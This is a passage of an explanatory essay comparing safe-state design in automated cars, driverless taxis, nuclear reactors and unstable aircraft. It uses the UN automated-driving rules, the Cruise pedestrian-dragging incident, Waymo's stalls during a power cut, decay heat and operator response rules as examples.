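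Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. The United Nations regulation therefore allows automated driving above 60 kilometres an hour only if the car can change lanes while bringing itself to a stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once instead of waiting ten seconds for the driver to take over. The regulation accepts that such a car may no longer meet all the requirements, so the fallback can be less effective after a severe failure than after a minor one.

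### The rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must keep monitoring them after sale.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary on a company blog, explains that the new rules separate features that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. A car that needs one must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, it must put itself into a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for a safe and controlled state.

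One of the two legal texts is a technical regulation that countries write into their own law, and the other, Regulation 185, lets countries recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 185 cannot count as adopted before late January 2027, because the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July and countries then have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). UN News expected entry into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

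Regulation 157 is still in use. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt only lane-keeping systems already approved under the new rules.

The new rules also change how a manufacturer proves that its car is safe. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on fixed tests with a pass mark than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. A fixed requirement such as a ten-second wait is easy to check, but no set of fixed tests could cover every place where a driverless car might have to stop. A safety case therefore makes sense, though its value depends on how well the regulator can find gaps in it.

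### Carmakers and the driver as a fallback

Several carmakers drew back from Level 3 just as the rules for it matured. Mercedes-Benz had raised the top speed of its Drive Pilot system in Germany from 60 to 95 kilometres an hour, but in January 2026 it left the system out of its updated S-Class, citing weak demand. Press reports said BMW would drop its Level 3 system from the 7 Series. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis had shelved a Level 3 system because of cost, technical difficulties and doubts about demand.

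Others are still going ahead. China gave its first permits for Level 3 cars in December 2025. They cover one Changan model, at up to 50 kilometres an hour in traffic jams, and one Arcfox model, at up to 80. General Motors plans to start selling a car in 2028 that lets drivers look away from the road.

The companies mostly gave commercial reasons for the withdrawals, so the withdrawals are not evidence that handover failed on the road. But the safety design probably added to the cost, because a car that may have to stop without the driver's help needs backup brakes, steering and power. The buyer gets little in return if the system works only on some motorways at moderate speeds.

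Mercedes turned instead to more capable Level 2 systems, in which the driver supervises throughout. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules allowing more of these features. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), from the European road-safety group ETSC, called this risky. A Level 2 system costs less partly because the driver is the backup. That driver isn't guaranteed ten seconds to take over, and in experiments people have looked straight at an obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it.

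### What remote staff can do

Driverless taxi companies employ people to help their cars from a distance. Waymo, which runs the largest American service, says its staff do not steer or brake. When a car cannot reliably determine something, such as whether a lane is closed, it sends them a query with live video. A worker can answer or suggest a route around an obstacle, but the car continues to drive itself and can reject the suggestion. Tesla told a US senator in 2026 that its staff could drive a car directly, but only at low speed and as a last resort.

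This arrangement suits a car that is already stopped or moving slowly, because a late answer delays the car but doesn't make it lose control. Nobody expects the worker to prevent a collision that is a second away. A wrong answer is more dangerous than a slow one. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin in January 2026 sent a worker a question about whether a school bus ahead had its warning signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus.

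The companies also need far fewer workers than they have cars. Waymo told the same senator that about 70 workers were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This works as long as the cars need help at different times.

### The Cruise car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

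Cruise commissioned an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why, and published the firm's analysis in January 2024. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was supposed to move the car out of traffic. A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

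Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision. San Francisco officials had already complained about driverless cars blocking streets and fire engines. Here the safest action was to stay still, but the car could have chosen it only if it had identified what it hit. A remote worker had little chance to help, because the pullover took only seconds.

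Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023 so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. It estimated that without the change, a crash of this kind with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would be expected to have about one to 13 such crashes in 127 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by September 2025.

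### The Waymo cars that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to much of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to traffic jams, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained the cause three days later. Its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights on the day of the power cut. But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that this was right. The company had introduced the check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late.

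Suppose, for illustration, that 70 workers each take a minute to answer a question and 1,000 cars each ask one every five minutes. The workers can answer 70 questions a minute, but 200 arrive, so the queue grows by 130 a minute. After ten minutes, a car that asks a question has 1,300 ahead of it and will wait almost 19 minutes.

The power cut was a common cause of failure, like ice on an aircraft's airspeed probes. It affected every car in the area at once and overloaded the staff they all relied on for help. Dozens of taxis waiting at junctions can delay ambulances, even if a single one would only be a nuisance, so a company can't judge whether stopping is a safe state by testing one car at a time. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively, which would make them rely less on staff.

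### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

Leveson pointed out that a nuclear plant, unlike an aircraft, can rely on shutdown as a primary safety measure. In most pressurised-water reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the fuel. If an instrument detects a dangerous condition, the protection system cuts the current and the rods drop into the fuel within a few seconds, ending the chain reaction. A power failure also releases the rods, just as a broken wire sets an old railway signal to "stop".

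The fuel still produces heat, because the radioactive atoms left by the reaction continue to decay. A common approximation gives this decay heat as a fraction of full power:

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, the formula gives:

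| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat (MW) | Water it could boil away each second (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 119 | 53 |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 | 14 |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 | 6 |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 4 | 2 |

A reactor's fuel continues to produce heat after shutdown, and without cooling this heat is enough to melt the fuel. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. All three cores melted, although the automatic shutdown had worked.

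### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear regulators set a period in which the plant has to be safe even if the operators do nothing, rather than asking designers to predict how fast an operator will react. In Britain, this period is typically 30 minutes under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles*. If a fault develops faster than this, safety systems should start automatically and no human action should be necessary. Canada's regulator expects new reactors to allow at least 30 minutes before anyone has to act in the control room, and an hour if someone has to go elsewhere in the plant.

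For the designer, the rule becomes a condition on how the plant behaves:

t_last − t_alarm ≥ 30 minutes

At t_alarm, the operators learn that they need to act, and t_last is the latest time their action would still work, assuming that only automatic systems have responded until then. If the time between the two is shorter than the operators need to respond, the designer has to automate the action or make the fault develop more slowly.

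One way to slow it down is to provide more water. In its first 30 minutes after shutdown, the reactor in the table gives off enough heat to boil away about 39 tonnes of water. If an operator has to start the supply of fresh water, the plant needs at least that much in reserve, so the tank's minimum size depends on a rule about operators. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay cool for 72 hours without operators or mains power, using water that flows down from a tank on the roof. The reactor in the table would need about 1,600 tonnes to last that long. That is about 42 times as much water for a period 144 times as long, because the heat falls with time.

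Most operators can press a button in far less than 30 minutes, so the extra time is for working out what has happened. They can get this diagnosis badly wrong. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down within seconds and emergency pumps began to add water. A valve had stuck open and was draining the cooling system, but the operators believed there was too much water because of a misleading water level reading. They cut back the flow from the pumps within minutes, and about half the core melted. A 30-minute rule would not have stopped them, because it removes the need to act early but still allows operators to do so. It helps mainly by giving them time to think without the delay making matters worse.

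### How an unstable aircraft compares

| System | Safe state | Time to reach it | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 car at 130 km/h | At rest, preferably off the road | About 19 seconds from the request | Steering, brakes, sensors and power |
| Driverless taxi | At rest, out of the way of traffic | Seconds, or longer if it has to find a place | The same, and often a link to remote staff before it can continue |
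| Reactor | Chain reaction stopped and fuel cooled | Seconds for the reaction; the fuel needs cooling for years | Water, somewhere for the heat to go and, in most designs, power |
| Unstable aircraft | On the ground | Minutes to hours | Motion sensors, flight computers, actuators and their power |

The car can wait ten seconds because its automation keeps driving in the meantime. If an X-29 lost its stabilising computers for ten seconds at its worst flight condition, a deviation would have time to double about 67 times. The aircraft would become unrecoverable long before then.

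The time needed to reach a safe state also determines how reliable a backup has to be. Suppose a car and an unstable aircraft have each lost every control channel but one, and that the last channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in an hour. The car needs it for 19 seconds, so the chance that it fails in that time is about 1 in 1.9 million. If the aircraft is an hour from a runway, the chance is 1 in 10,000, or about 190 times higher. A reactor may need cooling for weeks, but its staff can repair or replace a pump during that time, whereas an aircraft's crew cannot replace a flight computer in the air.
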